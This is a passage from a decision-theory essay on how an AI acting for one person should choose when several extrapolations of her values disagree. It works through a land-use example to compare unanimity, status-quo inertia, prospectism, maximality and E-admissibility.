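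Yudkowsky does not simply average either, although all his sources of spread can be given probabilities. He imagines that our distant future selves have an 80 per cent chance of placing enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. He does not think this is a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but it probably is a good reason to stop people destroying existing cheesecakes. An AI that maximized expected value might well start making cheesecake. He is cautious partly because of distance, since we cannot understand the reasons, but he also says that spread should weaken the case for a positive action faster than it weakens a warning.

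### What indeterminacy supports

In the other version of the Cabinet, the changes to Alpha's body and mind are so great that it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. The values of investing and refusing are the same as before, but there are no longer probabilities with which to average them. Supervaluation implies only that it is indeterminate which choice is better, which doesn't settle what Alpha should do.

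In Mara's case, supervaluation supports part of the policy of acting only on unanimous endorsement. Mixed use is definitely better than leaving the land alone, so the AI has a reason to choose it over doing nothing. But the woodland is not definitely worse than either of those options, so the AI does not yet have a reason to avoid it. The policy needs a further premise about how to act when there is no definite answer about which option is better.

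One way to supply the premise is to write it into the AI's goal. Williams illustrates the idea with a bowerbird that values blue things. It can make one new object that is definitely blue or two that are borderline blue. If it wants as many blue things as possible, it is indeterminate what it should do. If it counts a thing only when it is true that the thing is blue, and borderline statements are neither true nor false, it should make the one definitely blue object. Similarly, an AI could aim to do what Mara definitely wants. On some theories, though, a borderline statement is either true or false and it is indeterminate which. Adding the word "true" to the goal would not give this result on those theories, so the designers would have to require definite truth explicitly. They would still need a reason to want an AI with that goal.

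Under Williams's very different policy, an option is permissible if it is best on at least one sharpening, so Alpha may either invest or refuse. Decision theorists call this rule E-admissibility. Williams adds a method for choosing at random between permissible options, but the basic rule already conflicts with unanimity. Suppose it is indeterminate whether a patient is alive. An expensive treatment is best if the patient is alive, and no treatment is best if the patient is dead. The rule forbids a cheap, mediocre treatment that is best in neither case. It would also forbid mixed use on Mara's land, since u1 ranks the woodland first and u2 ranks the homes first.

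In Williams's later defense of this approach, someone who faces an indeterminate question should make up their mind. They might judge that an ambiguous remark was a promise, for example, and resolve to treat similar remarks as promises in future. A critic who called the decision wrong would have to take the opposite side on the same question, so the decision is immune from neutral criticism, although it is not definitely right. *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, which holds that there are no essentially diachronic norms of rationality, raises objections to Williams's theory and proposes alternatives.

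The rival view is that a person may pick an option without judging it to be better. Broome points out that such a choice can be rational. Buridan's ass, which starved between two bales of hay, was irrational because it failed to make one. If the woodland and the homes are on a par, Mara may pick either without changing her mind about anything.

Neither view shows that the AI may do the same on her behalf. According to Broome, Chang thinks that a hard choice is an opportunity to commit oneself, and that the commitment can create a new reason. Mara could commit herself to the woodland and so make it more valuable to her, but her AI cannot make that commitment for her. Williams's agent has to choose because there is no neutral option, whereas Mara's AI can often leave the question to her, and by default it leaves the land alone.

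Williams gives an argument that seems to favor unanimity. Someone who has promised a bowerbird something blue can bring a blue spoon or a fork that is borderline blue. He thinks both are permissible, but a moral agent will bring the spoon, because that is the only reliable way to keep the promise. Whether mixed use is like the spoon depends on what the AI owes Mara. If it must choose the best use of her land, mixed use definitely fails, because neither function ranks it first. If it need only improve on leaving the land alone, mixed use definitely succeeds, while the woodland succeeds on u1 and fails on u2. Indeterminacy therefore supports unanimity only if the AI is held to the second standard, and the case for that standard rests on the AI's limited authority to settle Mara's values for her.

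### When the AI does not know how much is indeterminate

In practice, an admissible set will often combine uncertainty with indeterminacy. Williams suggests handling uncertainty within each sharpening first, using whatever rule one would normally use, and treating the result as the recommendation of that sharpening. For example, suppose the AI has not finished simulating Mara's years of reflection with her family. It is 80 per cent confident that the result will be u2. Otherwise the result will be u3, which is the same as u2, and on the same scale, except that it gives mixed use −5. The expected value of mixed use after family reflection is then

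$$0.8\times 3+0.2\times(-5)=1.4.$$

Mixed use is still better than leaving the land alone after either kind of reflection, although it no longer dominates cleaning the well. If the AI had added u3 to the admissible set as a separate member, a possibility with a 20 per cent chance would have ruled out mixed use. An AI that mistakes ignorance for indeterminacy lets any unlikely hypothesis rule out an option. The opposite mistake may lead it to risk Mara's land on the basis of probabilities that do not correspond to anything.

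The AI may also be unsure whether there is a fact about which procedure is right. Williams leaves open how to combine uncertainty and indeterminacy in general, and it is not obvious how to weigh a rule that averages against a rule that requires agreement. But some choices do not depend on the answer. If both u1 and u2 rank an option above leaving the land alone, the option has higher expected value whatever probabilities and units the AI uses, and it is an improvement whichever way a chance process turns out. So the AI can choose mixed use over leaving the land alone without knowing which reading is correct. It needs to know only when it considers the woodland, which might be a reasonable gamble if one of the functions is correct but an imposition on Mara if neither is.

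## Dominance: what it takes for every extrapolation to endorse an option

"Every extrapolation endorses an option" can mean that the option is unanimously best, so that every function in the admissible set ranks it above all the alternatives. It can also mean that the option dominates a default, which is what the AI does when it lacks the authority to do anything else. In the second case, we call the option endorsed over the default.

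For Mara's land, no option is unanimously best, but both functions endorse cleaning the well and mixed use over leaving it alone.

Beating the default is an easier test than being unanimously best, since any unanimously best option also beats the default. But an option can beat the default and still be a poor choice. Cleaning the well beats the default, but mixed use dominates it, so an AI that chose to clean the well would pass up something both Maras prefer. The AI therefore has to compare the endorsed options with each other as well as with the default.

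### Bewley's inertia

Economists have studied a similar policy for people who do not know the relevant probabilities. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002, first circulated in 1986) builds on Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not.

Under uncertainty, Bewley's requirement that every probability distribution in a person's set must agree leaves many choices open. If someone holds one gamble and is offered another that is neither better nor worse, their preferences do not determine whether they will swap. Bewley therefore adds an inertia assumption, that a person leaves the status quo only for something they prefer. He also assumes that nobody follows a plan if another available plan dominates it. Suppose we replace the probability distributions with u1 and u2, and make leaving the land alone the status quo.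 Inertia then excludes the woodland and the homes, and the ban on dominated plans excludes both cleaning the well and leaving the land alone, so only mixed use remains.

Bewley claims only that inertia is consistent with rationality. He says it would be equally rational to choose a plan that is incomparable to the status quo. But inertia has a practical advantage, because people who swap freely between unranked options can lose money. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield describe someone who has no preference between A and B, or between A and a slightly better version of B. This person swaps A for B, pays ten cents to trade B for the better version, and then swaps that for A. They now have A again but are ten cents poorer, and they are willing to repeat the trades. Inertia prevents the loss by blocking the swap from A to B.

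*Why Not Subagents?* describes the same behavior in a pair who are offered trades for their current pizza. They accept a new topping only if both prefer it, so either can veto a trade. Either of Mara's two functions could block a change to her land in the same way.

Bewley wanted to explain how people behave, including their reluctance to buy or sell insurance when the odds are vague. For an AI, inertia is a design choice, and it needs more justification than being consistent with rationality. Mara could reasonably give up the status quo for an option incomparable to it, but her AI has only limited authority to settle what she values.

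Inertia can also do harm when the AI fails to look ahead. Bewley imagines someone who borrows against an uncertain future income and ignores a small chance that insurance will be offered later. If the offer comes, buying the insurance may fail to improve on their existing plan under at least one probability in the set, so they refuse it. But a plan to borrow slightly more and buy the insurance if it was offered would have been better under every probability from the start. An AI that considers each new option only when it arrives can similarly miss improvements that every extrapolation would endorse.

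### Redescribing the default

Inertia gives the status quo a privilege that no other option has, so it matters a lot what counts as the status quo. Bewley offers three versions. In the first, new alternatives come as a complete surprise, and the status quo is whatever the person had already planned. In the second, the person foresees the alternatives when choosing a plan for life, but the plan uses them only where doing so is an improvement. The third and loosest version recognizes that nobody can plan for everything, and says that people take up an unplanned option only if it looks like an improvement when they become aware of it.

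The status quo may therefore be a plan rather than the land's present condition. If Mara had arranged for the woodland before the AI took over, planting it might be the default. The following table shows which options both functions endorse over each possible default.

| Default | Values on u1 and u2 | Options endorsed over it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | (0, 0) | Clean the well, Mixed use |
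| Clean the well | (2, 2) | Mixed use |
| Mixed use | (3, 3) | None |
| Woodland | (10, −2) | None |
| Homes for relatives | (−2, 10) | None |

An AI that started from the woodland would keep it, although u2 ranks it last. If the same AI started from empty land, it would refuse to plant the woodland.

"Leave it alone" could mean the land as it is today or as it will be if nobody touches it. Suppose neglected land has a probability *q* of growing into woodland by itself and otherwise stays as it is. The expected utility of neglect is then 10*q* on u1 and −2*q* on u2. On u1, mixed use beats neglect only if *q* is below 0.3, and cleaning the well beats it only if *q* is below 0.2. If *q* is 0.4, an AI that measures improvement against today's land is allowed to start the mixed-use plan, while an AI that measures it against the forecast is not allowed even to clean the well.

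The outcome also depends on the order in which options arrive. In Bewley's surprise version, whatever the person accepts becomes the new status quo. Suppose a small lodge for visiting relatives is worth (1, 6) to Mara. If someone offers the lodge first, the AI builds it and then refuses mixed use because 3 is less than 6 on u2. If mixed use comes first, the AI accepts it and then refuses the lodge because 1 is less than 3 on u1. Bewley accepts that two people with identical preferences can likewise settle on different plans, and that neither will want to switch.

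Designers who knew which options they preferred could choose a default that favors those options. It would be safer to set the default before looking at the options, and to base it on what Mara would have had if she had never employed the AI. This still requires predicting what she would have done with the land, but not judging the merits of the options.

### How quickly agreement disappears

The two standards also differ in how much agreement they can expect from a larger set. Suppose the admissible set contains *K* functions, and each ranks *n* options in a random order, independently of the others. Whichever option the first function puts on top, each of the remaining *K* − 1 functions has a 1/*n* chance of putting it on top as well. The probability that some option is unanimously best is therefore

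$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^{K-1}=n^{1-K}.$$

To beat the default, an option needs only to be above it in every ranking. Each ranking puts it there half the time, so the probability is

$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{K}=2^{-K}.$$

Mara has a default option and four alternatives, so the last column below is four times the probability that a given alternative beats the default.

| Functions | Some option is unanimously best | A given option beats the default | Expected number that beat the default |
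|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 |
| 3 | 4% | 12.5% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.16% | 3.1% | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.00005% | 0.1% | 0.004 |

With ten functions, the chance of a unanimously best option is about one in two million. The chance that a given option beats the default under all ten is about one in a thousand, which is much higher but still too low for the AI to be useful.

When an AI considers more options, it is less likely that every function ranks the same one first, but the expected number of options that every function ranks above the default increases. That number is (*n* − 1)/2^*K*, so with ten functions, an AI would need to consider 1,024 alternatives to expect one that beats the default under all of them.

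Extrapolations of one person should agree far more often than random rankings, because they begin with the same memories, attachments and dislikes, and most of them learn the same facts. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that something Mara already cares about settles how an option compares with the default on every function, and that otherwise the functions rank the pair independently. If her existing concern is equally likely to favor either side, the probability that the option beats the default on all ten functions is

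$$0.6\times\tfrac12+0.4\times2^{-10}\approx0.30.$$

This is about 300 times the probability for independent rankings. It also never falls below 30 per cent, however many functions we add, because the shared concern decides most cases.

We should expect the most agreement about serious harms, such as the paperclips that presumably no later version of Fred would want. But even correlated functions may not all endorse an option. If each function has an independent 1 per cent chance of rejecting an otherwise popular option, the probability that a hundred functions all accept it is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Adding functions to the admissible set can only reduce the options that all of them endorse, so even rare and idiosyncratic objections add up.

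### Agreement about prospects and disagreement about outcomes

In the calculation, each function simply ranked one option above or below another. When options are risky, all the functions may agree on their expected utilities and still disagree about every possible outcome. Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) raised this problem for people who have no preference between two items and still have none after either is slightly improved.

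In a version for Mara's land, the AI must sign one of two sealed contracts. Someone has tossed a fair coin, and the AI hasn't seen the result. If it landed heads, the left contract is for the woodland and the right one is for the homes. If it landed tails, they are swapped. The left contract also carries a bonus worth 1 on both functions. Each pair in this table gives the value on u1, then on u2.

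| Contract | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (11, −1) | (−1, 11) | (5, 5) |
| Right | (−2, 10) | (10, −2) | (4, 4) |

Both functions rank the left contract higher, by 5 to 4. But if the coin landed heads, u1 ranks the contents of the left contract higher and u2 ranks the contents of the right one higher. If it landed tails, their rankings are reversed. The AI therefore knows that the two functions would disagree if the contents were known, but not which one would rank the left contract higher.

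Hare gives two competing ways to extend decision theory to this case. Prospectism judges an option by its prospect (its possible outcomes and their probabilities) and requires the AI to sign the left contract. Deferentialism allows people to defer to their better-informed selves, who would have no preference between the contracts, so the AI may sign either.

One argument for prospectism is that the AI knows of a reason to sign the left contract, which is the bonus, but knows of no reason to sign the right one. Hare also compares the case to one with a single sealed contract, for either the woodland or the homes, which the AI can sign with or without the bonus. It would be foolish to refuse the bonus. Signing with the bonus offers the same chances as the left contract, and signing without it offers the same chances as the right one. If only the chances matter, the AI should sign the left contract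 too.

Francis and Gustafsson defend the same conclusion in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. On their principle, a person must prefer one gamble to another if the first gives the same chances as the second, but of outcomes the person prefers. The left contract gives an even chance of an improved woodland or improved homes, and the right one gives an even chance of the ordinary versions.

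Bales and colleagues favor judging options by their outcomes. They call an option competitive if its result is no worse than any alternative's, however the world turns out, and they hold that competitive options are always permissible. Both contracts are competitive because, whichever way the coin lands, neither is better than the other on both functions.

They think the argument from reasons goes wrong by counting the bonus separately from what comes with it. In their counterexample, a charity offers two boxes to someone who has lost everything in a fire. One box has a voucher for a suit shop and the other has a voucher for a casual clothes shop, and a coin flip decides which is which. The right box also contains a dollar. If the coin lands heads, the casual voucher goes in the left box and the charity adds a suit to both boxes. The person wants a suit together with the casual voucher far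 more than any other combination, and only the left box can provide it. But if we count the items separately, both boxes offer the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, so they differ only by the dollar in the right box.

The example shows that we should evaluate whole outcomes, but prospectism already does that. It would recommend the left box if the utility functions reflected how much the person wanted the combination. So the example defeats one argument for prospectism but doesn't show that prospectism is false.

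Bales and colleagues also dispute the comparison with a single contract. The AI should take the bonus on a single contract whatever the odds, since it will be better off whichever use of the land the contract is for. With two contracts, the odds matter. If the probability that the left contract is for the woodland is *p*, u1 prefers the left contract only when *p* is above 11/24 and u2 only when *p* is below 13/24, so they agree only when *p* is between about 46 and 54 per cent. In Hare's own version, even a slight bias in the coin would end the agreement, because his set includes every complete ranking that fits the person's preferences, and on some of those rankings the difference between the two items is vastly larger than the bonus.

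*Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* criticizes both sides. If two options are comparable, one that is never worse is always at least as good, which is a strong reason to permit it. This doesn't follow if they are incomparable, so the principle that competitive options are permissible lacks that support. But the paper also objects that prospectism sometimes requires an option that is never better than its rival and may be worse.

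We can produce such a case by adding a one-in-ten chance that both contracts are void. If they are, the land stays as it is, and there is compensation worth 1 on each function if the AI signed the right contract. The left contract now has an expected utility of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 on both functions and the right one has 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7, so prospectism still requires the left contract. But if the contracts are valid, neither result is better on both functions, and if they are void, the right contract's result is better on both.

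If the AI must sign one of the original contracts, the case for the left one still seems stronger. Deferring to a better-informed Mara fits the idea of extrapolated values, but the AI cannot give her information it doesn't have. If we asked each extrapolated Mara what the AI should do given that it doesn't know how the coin landed, each would choose the left contract.

Signing either contract is harder to justify when the AI could leave the land alone. Even without a bonus, an even chance of the woodland or the homes has an expected utility of 4 on both functions, compared with 0 for leaving the land alone and 3 for mixed use. So an AI that required only unanimity about expected utility would toss a coin between the woodland and the homes, knowing that one of the functions would rank the result below leaving the land alone.

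*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) proposes a principle called negative dominance, which forbids this. Under this principle, one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. Neither the woodland nor the homes is better on both functions than leaving the land alone, so the coin toss is not better either. The principle does not count against the left contract when the right one is the only alternative, because the improved woodland is better than the ordinary woodland.

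Tarsney and colleagues use negative dominance to argue against incompleteness. They combine it with the principle that a lottery is better if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. With modest further assumptions, the two principles rule out many kinds of incomplete value. People who want to keep incompleteness must reject at least one premise, and those who think an option is better whenever every admissible utility function gives it higher expected utility have already rejected negative dominance.

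Designers could add negative dominance as a further condition on the AI, but it would be too easy to satisfy. A lottery that gave mixed use a 1 per cent chance, and the woodland and the homes 49.5 per cent each, would pass. A more effective condition would limit the probability of ending with a result that at least one function ranks below the default. That probability is 100 per cent for the coin toss, but only 10 per cent for a mixed-use plan that has one chance in ten of leaving the whole property as woodland. A limit between those two figures would allow the AI to choose the plan but not the coin toss.

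### Steering and preventing

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should need more agreement to steer the future into a narrow range of possibilities than to keep it out of one. The narrower the range, the more agreement the AI should need to steer into it, and the less it should need to avoid it. He wrote that the AI should be "conservative about saying 'yes'" and should "listen carefully for 'no'". He was writing about humanity, but the same idea applies to one person's extrapolations. Turning all of Mara's land into woodland should take more agreement than stopping someone from dumping chemical waste there, because the first settles the land's future in detail while the second leaves almost every use open.

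Requiring endorsement over a default creates a different asymmetry, between acting and not acting. Suppose a neighbor will build a road across the land unless the AI objects. The road is worth −8 on u1 and 1 on u2, and a successful objection would leave the land unchanged, at (0, 0). If the default is to do nothing, the road will be built, and the AI may not object because the road scores slightly higher on u2. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the road's low score on u1 might be enough to permit the objection, since objecting would prevent only one thing. A rule based on a default gives a similar result only if the default is the land without the road.

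Yudkowsky was dissatisfied with his rule by the time he finished the paper. He realized that he had been combining two projects, designing a pleasant world and designing a starting procedure that could discover what people wanted and replace itself with something better. A demand for broad agreement might suit the first project, but he feared it would create too much inertia in a starting procedure, because people could not agree on large departures from the programmers' original design. He did not want the procedure to "require unrealistic unanimity to leap to better meta-rules", the rules for changing other rules. He pointed out that if people have to compromise on how to get rid of compromise, they will almost never get rid of it. He moved his rules about agreement to the pleasant world, and would allow them in the starting procedure only if they did not obstruct its improvement.

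The same difficulty can arise with a single person. Suppose the designers of Mara's AI mistakenly record the woodland as her default instead of leaving the land alone. Correcting the record would lower the default's value on u1 from 10 to 0, so an AI that needed unanimous agreement to change its own rules would keep the mistake. The inertia that protects Mara from the AI's guesses about her values would also prevent this correction. The designers can avoid this by requiring unanimity only for decisions about the land and letting Mara, as she is now, correct the default herself.

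## Maximality and E-admissibility: two rules about what is permitted

Bewley's ban on dominated plans does not depend on having a default, so an AI could keep the ban and drop the inertia. The resulting rule, maximality, permits any option that no single available alternative dominates. Its main rival, E-admissibility, permits any option that is best according to at least one function in the admissible set. Williams's policy for indeterminate choices is based on E-admissibility. The two rules differ on whether mixed use of Mara's land is permitted.

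### The definitions and their origins

For a finite set of available options *A*, maximality permits

$$M(A)=\{x\in A:\ (\forall y\in A)(\exists u\in U)\ EU_u(x)\ge EU_u(y)\}$$

and E-admissibility permits

$$E(A)=\{x\in A:\ (\exists u\in U)(\forall y\in A)\ EU_u(x)\ge EU_u(y)\}.$$

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is", and the two formulas differ only in the order of these phrases. We may use a different function against each alternative to show that an option is maximal, but we need a single function on which it does at least as well as all the alternatives to show that it is E-admissible. If *U* has only one member, both rules reduce to maximizing expected utility.

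The term "maximal" comes from Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), according to Levi's *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999). Peter Walley adopted it in 1991 for decisions with sets of probabilities. Sen distinguishes maximality from optimality in *Reason and Justice*. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is better. Because Mara's shared ranking has gaps, it can have maximal options without an optimal one.

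Levi proposed E-admissibility (E for "expectation") in 1974 and developed it in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). *Hard Choices* (Levi 1986) applies the same idea to people who must act before resolving a conflict between their values. Its chapter *Choice and Foreknowledge* describes how a person's value commitments leave several permissible ways of evaluating the options. An option is V-admissible if it ranks best on at least one of these evaluations. If the permissible evaluations are the expected utilities given by the functions in *U*, V-admissibility and E-admissibility are the same rule.

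Levi's original definition assumed that the set contains every weighted average of its members. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues, 2022) drops that assumption, and the formula above does not need it.

### What each rule permits on Mara's land

Maximality forbids cleaning the well and leaving the land alone, because mixed use dominates both. It permits the other three options, because nothing dominates them. E-admissibility is stricter and permits only the woodland and the homes.

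| Option | u1 | u2 | Maximal | E-admissible | Endorsed over the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 | No | No | It is the default |
| Clean the well | 2 | 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Mixed use | 3 | 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Woodland | 10 | −2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Homes for relatives | −2 | 10 | Yes | Yes | No |

Mixed use would still never be the best option if weighted averages of u1 and u2 were added to the set. If u1 has weight *w* and u2 has weight 1 − *w*, the woodland is worth 12*w* − 2, the homes are worth 10 − 12*w*, and mixed use is worth 3. The woodland and the homes are both worth 4 when the weights are equal, and at any other weighting one of them is worth more than 4.

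E-admissibility therefore forbids the best of the options that both Maras prefer to doing nothing. Each of the two options it permits is worse than doing nothing according to one of the functions. E-admissibility is still coherent, since Levi designed it to identify rational choices rather than to limit what one party may do to another's property. But it gives the wrong result for an AI that is supposed to act only on agreement.

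The result is worse if the AI's only options are the woodland, the homes and leaving the land alone. Neither function ranks leaving it alone first, so E-admissibility requires the AI to plant or build. Without the homes, u2 ranks leaving the land alone first, so the AI is permitted to do that. Adding a second controversial project therefore makes it impermissible to refuse both.

Levi's main example has the same structure. One gamble pays $55 if a hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false, another loses $45 if it is true and pays $55 if it is false, and refusing both pays nothing. The person regards every probability for the hypothesis as permissible. At any probability, at least one gamble has an expected value of $5 or more, so refusing is not E-admissible. Refusing is permissible when only one of the gambles is available, because that gamble has a negative expected value at some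 probabilities.

### Why every E-admissible option is maximal

Suppose an option *x* is best on some function *u*. Then no alternative has a higher expected utility than *x* on *u*, so no alternative has a higher expected utility than *x* on every function. Nothing dominates *x*, so it is maximal.

This proof relies on the strict definition of dominance. Suppose adding a bench to the woodland raises its score on u2 by 1 and leaves its score on u1 unchanged. The woodland without the bench still ties for first place on u1, so it is E-admissible. If dominance allowed a tie on one function, the woodland with the bench would dominate it, and an E-admissible option would not be maximal. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, avoids the problem by removing such options before applying either rule.

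The converse is false, as mixed use shows. Mixed use has a higher value than the woodland on u2 and than the homes on u1, so neither dominates it, but no single function ranks it above both. With only two options, the two rules agree because there is only one alternative to compare.

Troffaes compares the rules in a larger example. Someone will toss a coin whose probability of heads is between 28 and 70 per cent, and the decision maker has six options.

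| Option | Heads | Tails | Maximal | E-admissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | No | No |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | No | No |

Option 2 has the highest expected value when the probability of heads is below 40 per cent, option 3 when it is between 40 per cent and two thirds, and option 1 when it is above two thirds. Option 5 is never best. It comes closest at 40 per cent, where it is worth 2.35 and options 2 and 3 are each worth 2.4. But no other option beats it at every probability in the range, so it is maximal.

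Option 5 is also the choice under Γ-maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the highest guaranteed expected value. The dispute over Mara's land can arise with other numbers too, because a safe compromise can be the most cautious choice and still fail E-admissibility.

### When the AI can toss a coin

If a fair coin toss between the woodland and the homes is added as an option, maximality forbids mixed use as well, because the toss is worth 4 on both functions and so dominates mixed use. Any lottery with a chance of woodland between 5/12 and 7/12 has the same effect, because it is worth more than 3 on both functions.

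Troffaes uses this kind of lottery to question maximality. Choosing option 2 with a probability of 20 per cent and option 3 with 80 per cent yields 2.4 on average whether the coin lands heads or tails, which is more than the 2.35 from option 5. He suggests that perhaps we should not call option 5 optimal. This argument does not work against an E-admissible option, which is best on at least one function. A lottery over the other options cannot beat it on that function, because the lottery's expected utility averages numbers that are no higher.

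*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) restates Walley's theorem that the two rules permit exactly the same options if every lottery over the options is available and the set of probabilities is convex and closed. A convex set contains all weighted averages of its members, and a closed set contains its boundary. The result carries over to values if we replace the probabilities with weights on utility functions.

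To see why, we can plot each option as a point, with its value on u1 along one axis and its value on u2 along the other. When all lotteries are available, the points fill a region without dents. An undominated option lies on the upper right edge, and we can draw a straight line through it that leaves the whole region on one side. The slope of the line gives weights for u1 and u2 at which that option is best. On Mara's land, the edge runs straight from the woodland to the homes, and with equal weights every lottery along it is worth 4. The coin toss is therefore E-admissible only if the set includes the equal average of u1 and u2. If the set contained only u1 and u2, the coin toss would be maximal but not best on either function.

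Schervish and colleagues show that the result can fail if the set is not closed. Their example has three states, with probabilities *p*1, *p*2 and *p*3. Option *f*1 pays 0.2 in every state. Option *f*2 pays 1 in the first state and nothing in the others. Option *g* pays −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2 in the three states, so its expected value is 0.2 − 2*p*1 + *p*2. The set contains the probabilities for which *p*1 is at most 1/3 and *p*2 is at most 2*p*1, except those where *p*2 equals 2*p*1 and *p*1 is 0.2 or less.

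*f*1 beats *g* when *p*1 is 0.2 or less, and *f*2 beats *g* when *p*1 is above 0.2, so *g* is never best and is not E-admissible. But no lottery between *f*1 and *f*2 beats *g* throughout the set. *f*1 alone ties with *g* along the remaining part of the boundary, and any lottery that gives *f*2 some chance does worse than *g* when *p*1 is just below 0.2 and *p*2 is close enough to 2*p*1. Therefore *g* is maximal even when every lottery is available.

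If we add the single point (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) to the set, all three options are worth 0.2 there, so *g* ties for best and becomes E-admissible. Maximality permits *g* both before and after the change. Schervish and colleagues conclude that E-admissibility does not reduce to comparing options in pairs, even when the AI can use any lottery. They also prove that Walley's result holds for open sets, which contain none of their boundary, if finitely many options generate all the lotteries. These exceptions will rarely matter to Mara's AI, since a finite list of utility functions together with all their averages is always closed.

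The availability of lotteries matters more. Walley thinks it reasonable to assume that all lotteries are available. Levi considers such cases exceptional, and points out that if every lottery were always available, nobody could face a choice between just two options. An AI can easily generate random numbers, so this objection is weaker here than in ordinary life. But Mara might object to letting chance settle the future of her land. And anyone who accepts negative dominance, the principle that Tarsney and colleagues proposed, will deny that the coin toss is better than mixed use, because neither result of the toss is better than mixed use on both functions.

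### The axioms that separate the rules

The disagreement can be traced to two axioms identified in *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020). A choice function takes any finite set of options and returns those that the decision maker does not reject. Rejecting an option means being convinced that the set contains a better one, perhaps without knowing which.

Both rules satisfy a condition that De Bock calls being Archimedean. It requires that adding the same payoffs to every option does not change which ones the decision maker rejects. Judgments that one option is better than another must also combine consistently. And if one option is better than another, it must still be better after subtracting some small enough amount from its payoffs.

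A choice function is binary if it keeps an option in a set exactly when it would keep that option in a two-way choice against each alternative. De Bock proves that a choice function is Archimedean and binary exactly when maximality produces it from some set of probabilities. An axiom called mixing gives E-admissibility instead. Roughly, a decision maker who would reject an option if lotteries over its rivals were available must also reject it when they are not.

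Mara's land shows why the two axioms conflict. The AI may choose mixed use when the only alternative is the woodland, and also when the only alternative is the homes. If its choice function is binary, it may therefore choose mixed use when all three are available. But the AI would reject mixed use if it could toss a coin between the other two, so if its choice function is mixing, it must reject mixed use even without a coin. De Bock proves that a choice function can satisfy all three conditions only if a single probability function represents it, in which case it maximizes expected utility. An AI that treats several extrapolations as admissible therefore has to give up one of the axioms.

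### Must a choice be best on some view?

Levi accepts that someone may be unable to settle on a single evaluation. But he insists that they may use any evaluation they have not ruled out, and that an option is impermissible if it is best on none of those evaluations. He compares this to belief, where one should never judge a proposition true after ruling out the possibility that it is true. In 1980 he allowed exceptions in special cases, but withdrew them after criticism from Teddy Seidenfeld.

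He also objects that maximality ignores how good or bad the options are. Suppose each gamble in his example instead paid $45 or lost $55. If the two outcomes are equally likely, both gambles now have an expected value of −$5, so refusing is best. E-admissibility forbids refusing in the original version but permits it in the new one. Maximality permits all three options in both versions, since no option dominates another in either.

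Maximality can lead to poor choices because it ignores the size of gains and losses. For example, a neglected, half-planted woodland might be worth 3.1 on u1 and −1.9 on u2. Compared with mixed use, it gains 0.1 on u1 and loses 4.9 on u2. Maximality still permits it, because mixed use is slightly worse on u1 and the full woodland is slightly worse on u2, but E-admissibility forbids it.

Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, applies his rule to compromises. George wants to stay the course in the Iraq War, Tony wants to cut and run, and both rank a phased withdrawal in between. They agree about the value of each possible consequence but assign different probabilities. Levi gives each man's favorite option a value of 1 and his least favorite a value of 0. If the phased withdrawal has a value below 0.5 for both men, Levi calls it "second worst" and forbids it,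 because no weighted average of their probabilities makes it best. If it has a value of at least 0.5 for both, he permits it, because some weighted average makes it best or equal best.

On the same scale, mixed use is worth 5/12 (about 0.42) to each Mara, so it is a second-worst compromise. It would need to be worth 4 in the original table to be permissible. Levi's test depends on including the averages. An AI that applied E-admissibility to u1 and u2 alone would forbid even a compromise worth 9.9 on both, which is hard to defend.

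One argument for maximality is that it forbids an option only when every extrapolation prefers the same alternative to it. If Mara asked why the AI had refused to consider mixed use, a defender of E-admissibility could reply that each of her extrapolations preferred something else. But if she asked what the AI should have done instead, the defender could not name an option that both extrapolations preferred. Maximality also makes the AI's choices more consistent across different sets of options. It satisfies property γ, which requires that an option permissible in each of several sets remain permissible when the sets are combined. E-admissibility violates this property because it permits mixed use against either rival alone but forbids it when both are available. Levi does not regard this as a defect, since he thinks we should expect this pattern from someone whose evaluation is unsettled.

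Which argument is stronger depends partly on what the spread represents. If one function is correct but unknown, the AI knows that something is better than mixed use. The same is true if "better" is vague, because every sharpening ranks some alternative higher. E-admissibility forbids an option when it is definite that some alternative is better, even if it is indefinite which one, whereas maximality forbids it only when a particular alternative is definitely better. On Rabinowicz's account of parity, nothing is better than mixed use, because no alternative ranks higher on both functions, so Levi's objection is much weaker.

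The AI may have a good reason to choose mixed use even where it is definite that some other option is better. Levi's comparison with belief works if choosing an option expresses the judgment that it is best. But Mara's AI need not make that judgment if it is authorized only to improve on the default.

### Recent criticism of maximality

A current debate about maximality concerns people who want to do as much good as possible but cannot foresee most of the consequences of their actions. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes maximality as a natural generalization of maximizing expected value. In his series of essays on unawareness, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that the expected values of our strategies are so imprecise that, from an impartial point of view, we have no reason to favor one over another.

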